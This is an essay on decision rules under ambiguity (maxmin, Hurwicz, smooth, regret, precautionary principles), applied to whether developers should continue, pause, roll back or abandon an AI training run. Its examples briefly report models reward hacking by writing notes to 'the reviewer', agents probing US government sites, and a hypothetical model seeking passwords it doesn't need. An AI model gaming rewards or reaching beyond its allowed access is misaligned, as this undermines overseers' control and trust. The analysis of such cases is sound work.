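# Deciding whether to halt a system whose long-run value cannot yet be judged

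## The choice between continuing, pausing and abandoning

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. One of its more awkward problems is how to decide whether a process already running should continue when nobody can yet judge whether its long-run effects will be good or bad on balance. Doctors face a version of this problem midway through a drug trial, as do governments when they intervene in the environment. The companies that build the most capable AI systems faced it several times in 2026. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed conflicting formal rules for such choices.

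Suppose a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, has used half of its planned computing time when the developers evaluate the unfinished model by testing what it can do and how it behaves. In several tests, the model searches for passwords it doesn't need. The developers cannot tell whether this is a quirk of the tests or a lasting tendency that more training will strengthen. The finished model might speed up medical research for years, or it might do irreparable damage. Meanwhile, the run costs money every hour and will continue by default.

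### Four options

The developers can *continue* the run, *pause* it with the option to resume, or *abandon* it for good. They can also *roll back*, which means returning to an earlier saved state, called a checkpoint, and continuing from there, usually after changing something. *Halting* means either pausing or abandoning.

Rolling back is probably the least familiar of these options outside computing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one case. In February 2026, the company's developers saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn its training rewards without doing the task. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, changed the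 training tasks and resumed. OpenAI chose pauses that year. In September, Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company would resume after one of them "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Four weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had resumed.

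Continuing, pausing, abandoning and rolling back can each be reversible or irreversible, depending on the circumstances. Continuing for another day is reversible as long as the model stays on the developers' own machines and they can still stop tomorrow, but not once they publish the model or it acts on the open internet. A pause is reversible in principle, but in practice staff leave, the lease on the computers runs out or a competitor finishes first, and then there may be nothing worth resuming. Developers who abandon a run intend never to resume it, but a later team can overrule them if they keep the checkpoint. If they delete it, the only way back is to pay for the run again. Rolling back destroys the discarded stretch of training unless someone keeps a copy.

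Pausing also has drawbacks while it lasts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company put its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour, and acknowledges "great cost and delays" from that summer's security work.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between "risk", which can be measured, and "uncertainty", which cannot. With a risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. When a situation is nearly unique, there is no such group. Developers training a model more capable than any before it have no earlier runs, equally capable and equally alarming, from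 which to estimate how often such runs go badly.

Knight conceded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how people act in one-off decisions. They turn their opinion into odds, as so many successes in so many trials, and treat those odds like any others. If he was right, the developers may as well choose a probability and act on it. Later theorists, including Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, made the argument more exact by showing that if someone's choices between bets obey certain axioms, an observer can work out numerical probabilities from those choices, which turns every uncertainty into a risk.

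The best-known reply is a thought experiment in the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite, since yellow wins in both bets. In each case people are picking the bet whose chances they know (30 in 90, then 60 in 90). Ellsberg reported that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage himself, kept to these choices after he had pointed out the conflict with the axioms.

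That evidence shows how people choose, but not that they choose well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the pattern as robust among many experimental subjects, but cites some experiments in which it was rarer than usually supposed. It also cites a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has rigged it. Ellsberg's description of the state of mind stands despite this dispute. He called it *ambiguity*, which here means uncertainty in which the evidence does not fix a single probability. It can arise when information is scarce, or when it is plentiful but conflicting. For example, the developers may have thousands of test transcripts and still disagree about what they mean. Ellsberg listed the results of research and development among the things likely to be ambiguous.

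*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, defines *deep uncertainty* as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. This is broader than ambiguity, which concerns only the probabilities. Two engineers who dispute whether a laboratory test predicts anything about behaviour outside the laboratory disagree about how the system works. Two directors who accept all the same facts may still disagree about whether a cure ten years sooner is worth a small chance of catastrophe, and testing the model will not settle that.

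### Size and sign

Not knowing how large an effect is differs from not knowing its *sign*, that is, whether it is good or bad on balance. Suppose abandoning a system is worth nothing and continuing is worth between +5 and +500. The developers know they should continue, even though the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom. If continuing is instead worth between −20 and +20, far less is at stake, but they don't know whether to continue or abandon the system.

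Even good data can fail to show whether a treatment helps or harms. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out the algebra for medical treatments, which a small example can illustrate. Of 1,000 patients, 500 took a drug and 400 of them recovered; of the 500 who did not take it, 200 recovered. If everyone had taken the drug, those 400 would still have recovered, but anywhere from none to all of the other 500 might have, so the recovery rate would be between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, the rate if nobody had taken it would be between 20% and 70%. The drug's effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 70. The higher recovery rate among patients who took the drug does not settle the matter, because doctors may have given it to those who were already getting better.

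*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes data in this position as "silent on the sign" of the effect. Assuming that the drug never harms anybody narrows the range to between 0 and +70, but the sign then comes from the assumption. A randomised trial does better, because the untreated patients show roughly what would have happened to the treated ones. But nobody can run such a trial on a single world, which will either get the finished model or not. Long-run value poses a further difficulty because the calculation relied on recovery rates lying between 0 and 100%. *Coping with Inductive Risk* concludes that when outcomes have no such limits, the data alone place no bounds on the average effect.

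Solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, is an example from outside AI. Scientists know roughly how large its immediate effect would be because large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 cooled the globe by about half a degree Celsius. It is much less clear whether the long-run value would be positive or negative. Decades of spraying would spare many people extreme heat, but it might also shift rainfall away from regions that depend on it and weaken the will to cut emissions. Abandoning the programme would not restore the world as it was before. If greenhouse gases had kept building up in the meantime, an abrupt stop would quickly bring back the suppressed warming.

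Developers of advanced AI themselves disagree about whether its long-run value is positive or negative. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, but warns against using that need as an excuse for recklessness. If he is right about defence, halting would also harm people. Philosophers call an extreme form of this uncertainty cluelessness.

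### The halted-run example

Suppose the half-trained system will turn out to be either good or bad in the long run. Continuing the training run is worth +100 if the system is good and −150 if it is bad, while abandoning the run is worth 0 either way. The units are arbitrary, so multiplying every figure by ten would not change any decision.

The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If q is the probability that the system is bad, the expected value of continuing is (1 − q) × 100 + q × (−150) = 100 − 250q.

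| Option | If good | If bad | Expected value | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +100 | −150 | 100 − 250q | +75 | +25 | 0 | −25 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table does not yet have rows for pausing or rolling back, because their value depends on what the developers would learn and what would be lost through the delay.

After the alarm, the evidence leaves open any value of q from 0.1 to 0.5. One evaluator thinks the tests were badly built and puts q at 0.1, while another thinks they caught something real and puts it at 0.5. All the values in this range form the *set of probabilities*, which replaces a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests thinking of the set as a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion and revise it in the ordinary way as evidence comes in. In the halted-run example, every member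 below 0.4 would continue and every member above 0.4 would abandon. The expected value of continuing falls from +75 at q = 0.1 to −25 at q = 0.5.

The set does not mean that all values from 0.1 to 0.5 are equally likely. If they were, the developers could average them and would again have a single probability, 0.3. Many people would average them, or would pick 0.3 as their best guess because it lies in the middle. They would then continue, because continuing is worth +25 at 0.3.

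Another company might have seen the same alarm in 1,000 similar runs, 300 of which turned out badly. It too would put q at 0.3 and expect +25 from continuing. A board that sees only the +25 cannot tell the two companies apart, so it would not know that in the first, a competent evaluator thinks continuing is a losing bet. A small change in the guess can also reverse the sign of the expected value. A best guess of 0.39 makes continuing worth +2.5 and one of 0.41 makes it worth −2.5, and Ellsberg suspected that in ambiguous situations such a guess might vary "almost hourly" with a person's mood. The economist Charles Manski calls analysis that ignores this uncertainty "incredible certitude". His *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that planners who take their analysis to be free of error make poor decisions and overlook the value of research that might correct it. These mistakes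 arise when people forget that a probability such as 0.3 was a guess. People who remember this can put q at 0.3 and still want another test.

The payoffs matter as much as q does. If the loss were 100 or less instead of 150, no committee member would object to continuing, and if it were 900 or more, none would object to abandoning. The disagreement over q affects the choice only when the loss is between those figures, and under deep uncertainty people also disagree about the payoffs.

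### What to ask of a rule

Somebody has to act, so a rule for this choice should select an option. The cautious rule "Prefer one option only when every member of the committee prefers it" selects none in the halted-run example, because the members disagree. Some philosophers think that giving no verdict is the honest response. Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, distinguishes being undecided between two options from being indifferent between them. Suppose that abandoning the run earned a refund worth +1. Developers who had judged the two options exactly equal would now abandon it, but developers who face a range from −25 to +75 would still be undecided. Kaplan's point seems right as an account of what they are entitled to believe, but it does not settle what they should do about a run that continues while they deliberate.

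New evidence can change the verdict, and often should, but the developers should keep judging by the same rule. If a better test brought every member of the committee below 0.4, they should continue. But suppose that they abandon the run on Monday because q might be as high as 0.5. On Tuesday they learn that it might be as high as 0.45, and they restart the run because their best guess is only 0.3. Continuing is still a losing bet at 0.45, and their best guess was also 0.3 on Monday, so the new evidence gave them no reason to switch from judging by the highest plausible value to judging by their best guess.

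Finally, the decision should not depend on an arbitrary choice of how to describe the possibilities. Ellsberg noticed that people who keep to Savage's axioms tend, when in doubt, to fall back on some form of the principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Suppose the developers list two possibilities, a good system and a bad one. Then q is 1/2, continuing is worth −25, and they abandon the run. If a colleague instead divides the good systems into those that help mainly in medicine, mainly in engineering, or in both, the list has four entries, only one of them bad. Then q is 1/4, continuing is worth +37.5, and the run goes on, even though nobody has learned anything new about the system.

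## Decision rules for unknown probabilities: worst case, weighted and regret

The urn of red, black and yellow balls is one of two experiments in Ellsberg's 1961 paper. The other uses two urns with 100 balls each. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, anywhere from all red to all black. Ellsberg described pairs of bets, each paying $100 for the right colour and nothing otherwise, and asked people which bet in each pair they would take.

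Most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black when both bets are on the same urn. Yet most prefer to bet on the known urn rather than the unknown one, whichever colour they are betting on. Let r be the probability they assign to drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red implies that r is below 1/2. Preferring it for black implies that 1 − r is below 1/2, so r is above 1/2. No value of r satisfies both conditions, whatever the prize.

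Ellsberg gathered these answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he also cited favourable laboratory results by J. S. Chipman. The preference does more than break ties, because many people still bet on red from the known urn when it held only 49 red balls to 51 black, giving up a little to know their chances.

Choices like these conflict with Savage's sure-thing principle: if two options pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them. In the three-colour urn, a bet on red and a bet on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Adding $100 for yellow to each turns them into bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The addition favours neither bet, yet many people switch from the red bet to the black one.

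A rule that compares only the payoffs cannot explain the switch, because all four bets pay $0 at worst and $100 at best. Their expected payoffs differ, however. A bet on red is worth $33, while a bet on black is worth between $0 and $67. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $67, and one on "red or yellow" between $33 and $100. People who compare the lower ends of these ranges will choose red in one pair and "black or yellow" in the other, as Ellsberg's subjects usually did.

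### The worst-case rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this comparison into a general rule:

value of an option = its lowest expected value over the set of probabilities

The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest worst-case value. In the halted-run example, continuing is worth −25 at its lowest, when q = 0.5, and abandoning is worth 0, so the developers abandon the run. They would do so even if one committee member put q at 0.5 and fifty put it at 0.1.

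Two axioms matter most. One is *uncertainty aversion*, which means that someone who finds two options equally good finds a random mixture of the two at least as good as either. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn will win with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the urn holds. The coin toss removes the ambiguity, which someone who dislikes ambiguity will value.

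*Certainty independence* means that mixing two options with the same constant payoff, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. The usual independence axiom in expected utility theory extends this to mixtures with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened that axiom because a third option whose payoff varies can hedge one of the two options and not the other. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certainty independence, uncertainty aversion and three more routine axioms chooses as if applying the worst-case rule to some set of probabilities.

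This theorem does not show that anyone ought to have such preferences, and acting on them can mean giving up a large gain for a small one. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give an example without probabilities, so the worst case is the lowest payoff. Suppose a firm faces either a recession or a boom. One plan earns 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another earns 1 in a recession and 10 in a boom. The worst-case rule selects the second plan, which gives up 10 in a boom to gain 1 in a recession.

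The axioms usually used to justify the rule go back to the mathematician John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). Puppe and Schlag show that these axioms do not always require the firm to consider the recession. If every possible payoff in a recession is lower than every possible payoff in a boom, a rule based only on the boom payoffs also satisfies the axioms. In such cases, the firm needs a separate argument for being pessimistic.

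### Weighting the worst case

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, proposed a compromise in 1951. Choose a weight w between 0 and 1 for the worst case and give the rest to the best case:

score = w × worst + (1 − w) × best

Continuing has an expected value of −25 at worst and +75 at best, so its score is 75 − 100w, against 0 for abandoning. The developers continue if w is at most 0.75, the point at which the two options tie. Setting w to 1 gives the worst-case rule. A fairly pessimistic board that set w at 0.7 would still continue, with a score of +5.

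Hurwicz had in mind situations where people cannot assign probabilities. In those situations the rule uses the raw payoffs, +100 and −150, so the score is 100 − 250w and the developers continue only if w is at most 0.4. This is the expected-value formula with w in place of q, so a board that refuses to give a probability but sets w at 0.5 acts exactly like a board that thinks the system has an even chance of being bad.

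The resemblance ends when there are more than two possible worlds. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of a proof by Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow that starts from harmless-looking assumptions. One is that only the payoffs matter, not which world each belongs to. Another is that merging two worlds changes nothing if each option has the same payoff in both.

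Take three possible worlds and three options:

| Option | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −150 | −150 | +100 |
| B | −150 | +100 | +100 |
| C | +100 | +100 | −150 |

We can merge worlds 1 and 2 because A has the same payoff in both, and so does C. A's payoffs are then −150 and +100, and C's are +100 and −150. These are the same payoffs in a different order, so A and C are equally good. C is also B with the worlds rearranged, so A and B are equally good too. But B is never worse than A and is better by 250 in world 2. Requiring B to be better for that reason contradicts the other assumptions.

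I would not expect many boards to accept that A and B are equal, and developers with some evidence need not accept it.

If the evidence rules out a 0.9 probability that the system is bad, for example, a set of probabilities preserves that information, which a rule based only on the raw payoffs would leave out.

Ellsberg thought complete ignorance was rare, and his rule starts from a best guess. It gives weight p to the expected value under that guess and 1 − p to the lowest expected value in the set, where p measures confidence in the guess. With a best guess of 0.3, continuing scores 25p − 25(1 − p), or 50p − 25, so the developers continue if p is at least 0.5. Unlike Hurwicz's w, which can be a matter of temperament, p should rise as evidence comes in, but Ellsberg gave no formula for how fast it should rise.

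### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use every probability in the set instead of only the extremes. The decision-maker calculates an option's expected value under each probability, passes each result through a function φ, and averages them using weights for how plausible each probability is:

value of an option = weighted average of φ(expected value)

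If φ is a straight line, the weights and probabilities combine into a single probability and the rule becomes ordinary expected value. If φ bends downwards, a fall in expected value hurts more than an equal rise helps, so the decision-maker dislikes options whose expected value depends heavily on which probability is right. Economists model aversion to ordinary risk the same way, with a curve over payoffs.

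The main axioms are that people maximise expected utility when they know the chances, that they also do so when betting on which probability is right, and that they value ordinary options consistently with those bets. They may be more cautious in those bets than when they know the chances, and φ represents the extra caution.

In the halted-run example, suppose the developers give equal weight to q = 0.1 and q = 0.5 and use φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), where a smaller θ means more aversion to ambiguity. Abandoning is worth φ(0) = −1. The expected values of continuing are +75 and −25. At θ = 50, φ turns these into −0.22 and −1.65, which average −0.94. This is higher than −1, so the developers continue. At θ = 25, φ gives −0.05 and −2.72, which average −1.38, so they abandon. The decision changes at a θ of about 41.

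These results may be easier to read as the sure payoff that would be just as good as continuing, which is +3.3 at θ = 50 and −8.1 at θ = 25. This payoff approaches +25, the ordinary expected value at q = 0.3, as θ grows, and −25, the worst-case value, as θ shrinks towards zero.

The model is attractive because it separates what people believe from how much ambiguity bothers them. Two directors who both have a θ of 25 can still disagree because one gives 65% of the weight to q = 0.1, which is just enough for that director to continue. In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues, a manager hears different probabilities of success from several experts and can weight them by how credible each expert seems. But developers who cannot choose between 0.1 and 0.5 may have no better basis for weighting them equally than for picking one, and few boards could say what their θ is.

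### Two versions of regret

Savage, whose axioms Ellsberg attacked, also studied a rule based on regret, the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded. In the rule's original form, the decision-maker picks the option whose largest regret across the possible states of the world is smallest. The largest regret is 150 for continuing, which occurs if the system is bad, and 100 for abandoning, which occurs if it is good, so the developers abandon.

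They can instead calculate regret from the expected values at each probability in the set. At q = 0.1, continuing is worth 75 more than abandoning, so abandoning has a regret of 75. At q = 0.5, continuing has a regret of 25. Continuing now has the smaller maximum regret (25, compared with 75 for abandoning), so the developers continue.

The two versions disagree because regret by state does not use the evidence about q. With only two options, minimising the largest regret gives the same choice as using the midpoint of the probability range. Regret by state allows any q from 0 to 1, so the midpoint is 0.5, where continuing is worth −25. The set runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so its midpoint is 0.3, where continuing is worth +25. Developers who minimise regret over the set therefore make the same choice as they would with the best guess of 0.3, without having to claim that 0.3 is especially likely.

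Neither version explains the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urns. In the three-colour urn, the expected value of betting on black could be up to $33 higher or lower than that of betting on red. The same is true of "black or yellow" compared with "red or yellow", so anyone minimising regret would be indifferent within each pair. The case for regret must rest on other grounds, such as how it treats losses that no option can avoid.

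However, under the regret rule, adding an option that would be rejected can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme worth +200 if the system is good and −400 if it is bad. Measured by state, its largest regret is 400, so developers following the rule would not choose it. But it raises the best result available if the system is good from 100 to 200, which raises abandoning's largest regret from 100 to 200. Continuing's largest regret is still 150, so developers who were going to abandon the run now continue it.

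This violates a principle that theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, even identifies perceived ambiguity with violations of it. For a board, the practical worry is that whoever draws up the list of options can change the decision by adding one that has no chance of being chosen.

### A changed baseline

So far, abandoning has been worth 0 whether the system is good or bad. Suppose instead that the system is meant for defence. In one possible world attackers already have dangerous tools. There the system is good, because finishing it prevents damage of 100 that would otherwise occur. In the other world no attack is coming, and the finished system only does harm of its own. The payoffs might then be:

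| Option | If good | If bad | Expected value | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | −150 | −150q | −15 | −75 |
| Abandon | −100 | 0 | −100(1 − q) | −90 | −50 |

Continuing is still better than abandoning by 100 if the system is good and worse by 150 if it is bad. The difference in expected value is therefore still 100 − 250q, and someone who assigns a single probability q to the system being bad makes the same choice as before. But the lowest expected values are now −75 for continuing and −90 for abandoning, so the worst-case rule selects continuing.

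The other rules divide in the same way. Each pair of figures in the next table lists continuing first and abandoning second. The smooth model's figures are equivalent sure payoffs. The regret figures are the largest regrets, so lower is better.

| Rule | Original baseline | Changed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at q = 0.3 | +25, 0: continue | −45, −70: continue |
| Worst case | −25, 0: abandon | −75, −90: continue |
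| Hurwicz, w = 0.8 | −5, 0: abandon | −63, −82: continue |
| Smooth, θ = 25 | −8.1, 0: abandon | −59.8, −77.3: continue |
| Regret by state | 150, 100: abandon | 150, 100: abandon |
| Regret over the set | 25, 75: continue | 25, 75: continue |

In the original example, only the expected value of continuing depended on q. Now the expected values of both options depend on it, in opposite directions. Continuing has its lowest expected value when q is 0.5, and abandoning has its lowest when q is 0.1. The worst-case rule therefore evaluates the two options at different probabilities, although at most one of those probabilities can be correct.

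Certainty independence does not prevent the reversal because the changed table subtracts 100 only if the system is good. If the developers had subtracted 100 from every payoff, the condition would have prevented it, since the worst cases would be −125 and −100 and they would still abandon. Regret is unaffected in either case because the subtraction lowers every option in a state equally, including the best one. Puppe and Schlag's results show that, among rules that meet their shared conditions, the worst-case rule is unaffected by rejected options but sensitive to unavoidable losses that differ between states, while regret by state is unaffected by those losses but sensitive to rejected options.

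The figures in the changed table are the regrets by state from the original example, with minus signs. Applying the worst-case rule to this table therefore means averaging those regrets under each probability and choosing the option whose largest average is smallest. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) develop a version of this rule that gives less weight to less plausible probabilities.

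People who call halting the safe option usually have the original table in mind. Halting is safe there because the example assumes that its value does not depend on the disputed probability. If the developers instead measured values relative to continuing, continuing would be worth 0 in both states and halting would be worth −100 or +150. Halting's lowest expected value would then be −75, and continuing would look like the safe option.

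A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that the baseline is not a free choice, because the payoffs should describe how well things go overall in each state. The original and changed tables then describe different worlds, in which different choices may be right. That seems a fair answer in principle, but in practice the developers cannot get a cautious answer from the rule until they know how the world would fare without the system, both if the system is good and if it is bad.

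Ellsberg noticed that his own rule also tends to favour familiar courses of action, whose odds people think they know, over innovations, and may do so "even perhaps at high risk". This tendency is harder to apply to a training run, because letting it continue is the default but produces a system unlike any before it.

### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

Ellsberg imagined an impatient defender of Savage's axioms asking, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?" when the best guess already accounts for them. The cautious person answers that they would trust their best guess if the stakes were pennies, but with more at stake they also want to know how much they might reasonably expect to lose. Ellsberg did not claim to have settled the argument, though he said he violated the axioms himself.

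Critics can make a sharper objection using the coin toss from the worst-case rule. If players may choose their own colour, they can toss a coin to pick it, which gives them an even chance of winning with the unknown urn and no reason to pay extra for the known one. Ellsberg prevented this by fixing the colour in each bet, and he acknowledged that coin tosses might change people's choices.

Lotteries also produce an odd result in the changed-baseline example, where the worst-case rule favours deciding the run's future by chance. If the developers continue with probability 0.4 and abandon with probability 0.6, their expected value is −60 whatever q is, which is better than the worst case of either option alone. Someone with a single value for q never gains by randomising. A board might reasonably find a lottery hard to explain to anyone harmed by its outcome.

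Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009) that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would find "absurd or irrational", such as turning down information and letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. The halted-run example can already illustrate the effect of sunk costs, but turning down information raises questions about planning over time.

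Suppose the company had once promised to pay a supplier 100 if auditors judged the half-trained model good. It would owe the money whether or not it finished the run. Subtracting this debt from the original payoffs produces exactly the changed table, so the worst-case rule now selects continuing instead of abandoning, even though neither choice avoids the debt.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that the seemingly unreasonable behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In this example, the debt falls due only if the system is good, which is also when continuing pays off, so continuing hedges against the debt. This makes the reversal understandable, but the explanation is more convincing for a company protecting its own finances than for one trying to judge whether the system will benefit the world, since paying a supplier does not change whether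 it will.

*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) defends violations of the axioms on different grounds. It argues that without information, any choice of a single probability is arbitrary, and that admitting one lacks information is more rational than pretending to have it. This is a good reason for the developers to report a range from 0.1 to 0.5, but not a reason to act on the bottom of the resulting range of values. They could admit the same ignorance and minimise regret, or decline to rank the options.

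### Who sets the bounds?

Except for regret by state and the raw-payoff version of Hurwicz's rule, all these rules depend on which probabilities the developers include in the set. In the original example, the worst-case rule depends only on the highest probability. If everybody else is below 0.4, a single evaluator who moves from 0.4 to 0.41 stops the run. Under regret over the set, a single evaluator is less able to change the decision. If the lowest probability is 0.1, the highest would have to exceed 0.7 before the developers abandoned the run.

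Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem infers a set of probabilities from a person's choices, so it does not supply the bounds that the developers need in order to choose. Klibanoff and colleagues add that such a set can mix information with attitude. An upper bound of 0.5 might mean that the evidence cannot exclude 0.5, or that a nervous evaluator added a margin. If the developers apply the worst-case rule to that bound, they may be counting their caution twice.

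Data can help, but somebody still has to choose a confidence level. Suppose the developers had seen 100 comparable runs, 30 of which turned out badly. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate a margin of error, gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of bad runs with an upper end of about 0.396. At that rate, continuing is worth +1, so the worst-case rule selects continuing. The 99% interval from the same 100 runs has an upper end of about 0.427, where continuing is worth about −7, so the rule selects abandoning.

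## Precautionary principles and the objection that they forbid everything

Most of the rules so far need a range of probabilities, and the developers may not have one they trust. Governments face the same difficulty with new chemicals and technologies. In the past, regulators often waited for proof of harm. By the time someone had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. Under a *precautionary principle*, people should act against a serious threat before they have proof of harm.

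Most precautionary principles have the same three elements, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, which cites analyses by Per Sandin and Neil Manson. The *harm condition* sets how bad the threatened outcome must be, and the *knowledge condition* sets how much evidence of the threat is needed. The *remedy* is what people should do if both conditions are met.

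### Weak and strong versions

The two best-known texts, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and the Wingspread Statement, fill in these parts differently. The Rio Declaration came out of a United Nations conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread Statement in 1998.

| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
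| Knowledge condition | A threat exists, without "full scientific certainty" | A threat exists, though science has not settled every causal link |
| Remedy | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures; those who propose the activity bear the burden of proof |

The Rio text is a weak version because it only rejects an excuse for inaction. Suppose the developers could disconnect the training machines from the internet at a cost of 2, which would cut the loss from a bad system from 150 to 100. Even at q = 0.1, this would save 5 on average, so every committee member thinks it worthwhile. Under the Rio principle, the developers cannot delay this just because nobody has proved the model is dangerous. But the principle does not settle whether they should abandon the run, because the committee disagrees about whether that is worth the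 cost. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard not to see the Rio text as a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before recommending cost-effective measures.

Under a strong version of the principle, uncertainty is itself a reason to act. If the developers follow the Wingspread text, they must halt until they have shown that the system is safe. They can do this by meeting an agreed threshold short of certainty. Suppose the threshold is a q of 0.05 and new tests lower every committee member's estimate to 0.1. They all now value continuing at +75, and even the worst-case rule selects it, but the strong principle still keeps the run halted because 0.1 is above the threshold.

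Placing the burden of proof on developers gives them a reason to test whether a system is safe, whereas letting them continue until somebody proves it dangerous gives them a reason to avoid looking for dangers. Once the system is running, it is less clear who bears the burden. A board could require a justification for continuing, or it could treat continuing as the status quo and demand proof from whoever wants to halt the system.

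### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions fail for a more basic reason. He says such a principle "leads in no directions at all", because in the cases that matter every available step creates some risk to health or the environment. The principle therefore forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

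In the previous section's example of the defensive system, continuing could lose 150 and abandoning could lose 100. Pausing leaves people exposed to attack while the pause lasts, and rolling back the run may still produce a bad system. All four options could lead to harm and nobody can prove any of them safe, so the strong principle forbids them all.

The original table seems to avoid the objection because it gives abandoning a value of 0, which treats a cure that never arrives as a missed benefit and not as a harm. Patients whom the cure would have saved could reasonably dispute that description.

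Outside AI too, people who agree on every figure can disagree about which option is the precaution. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lake seems to be dying and nobody is sure why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might achieve nothing, and would in any case do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without. The worst-case rule therefore favours leaving the lake alone, which Hansson considers the precautionary choice. Minimising the largest regret favours treatment, because the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without.

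### Gardiner's restricted worst-case rule

One reply to Sunstein is to apply precaution only in certain circumstances. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended using the worst-case rule when four conditions, which he took from John Rawls, are met. The table shows whether the alarm in the halted-run example meets them.

| Gardiner's condition | Does it hold mid-run? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure | Largely. The evidence leaves q anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, though it does exclude the extremes |
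| The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees | No. The possible gain of 100 is two-thirds the size of the possible loss |
| The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes | Only if the loss of 150 stands for something like a mass catastrophe and not an expensive security breach |
| The outcomes are realistic | Probably. A model that searches for passwords it doesn't need could plausibly go on to misuse them |

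The second condition usually decides the matter. It could hold if the finished model would be only slightly better than one already on sale, but not if the model would bring cures years earlier. Jonathan Aldred has suggested that the condition can also be met by holding that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Someone who thinks this about the loss of 150 would say the example's figures misdescribe that loss, since they allow a gain to make up for it.

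The third condition also requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. In the defensive example it may not be, because halting could lose 100. If it is not, Gardiner's principle does not apply, so it does not forbid everything, but the developers still have to choose without its guidance.

Gardiner argues that his principle fits cases where most people already accept precaution, such as buying insurance. He thinks disagreements about climate policy are about whether the principle's conditions hold, for example which outcomes are unacceptable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies that several precautionary practices from navigation better match people's intuitions about such cases, and that these practices do not fall on a single scale from weak to strong.

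### Steel's consistency requirement

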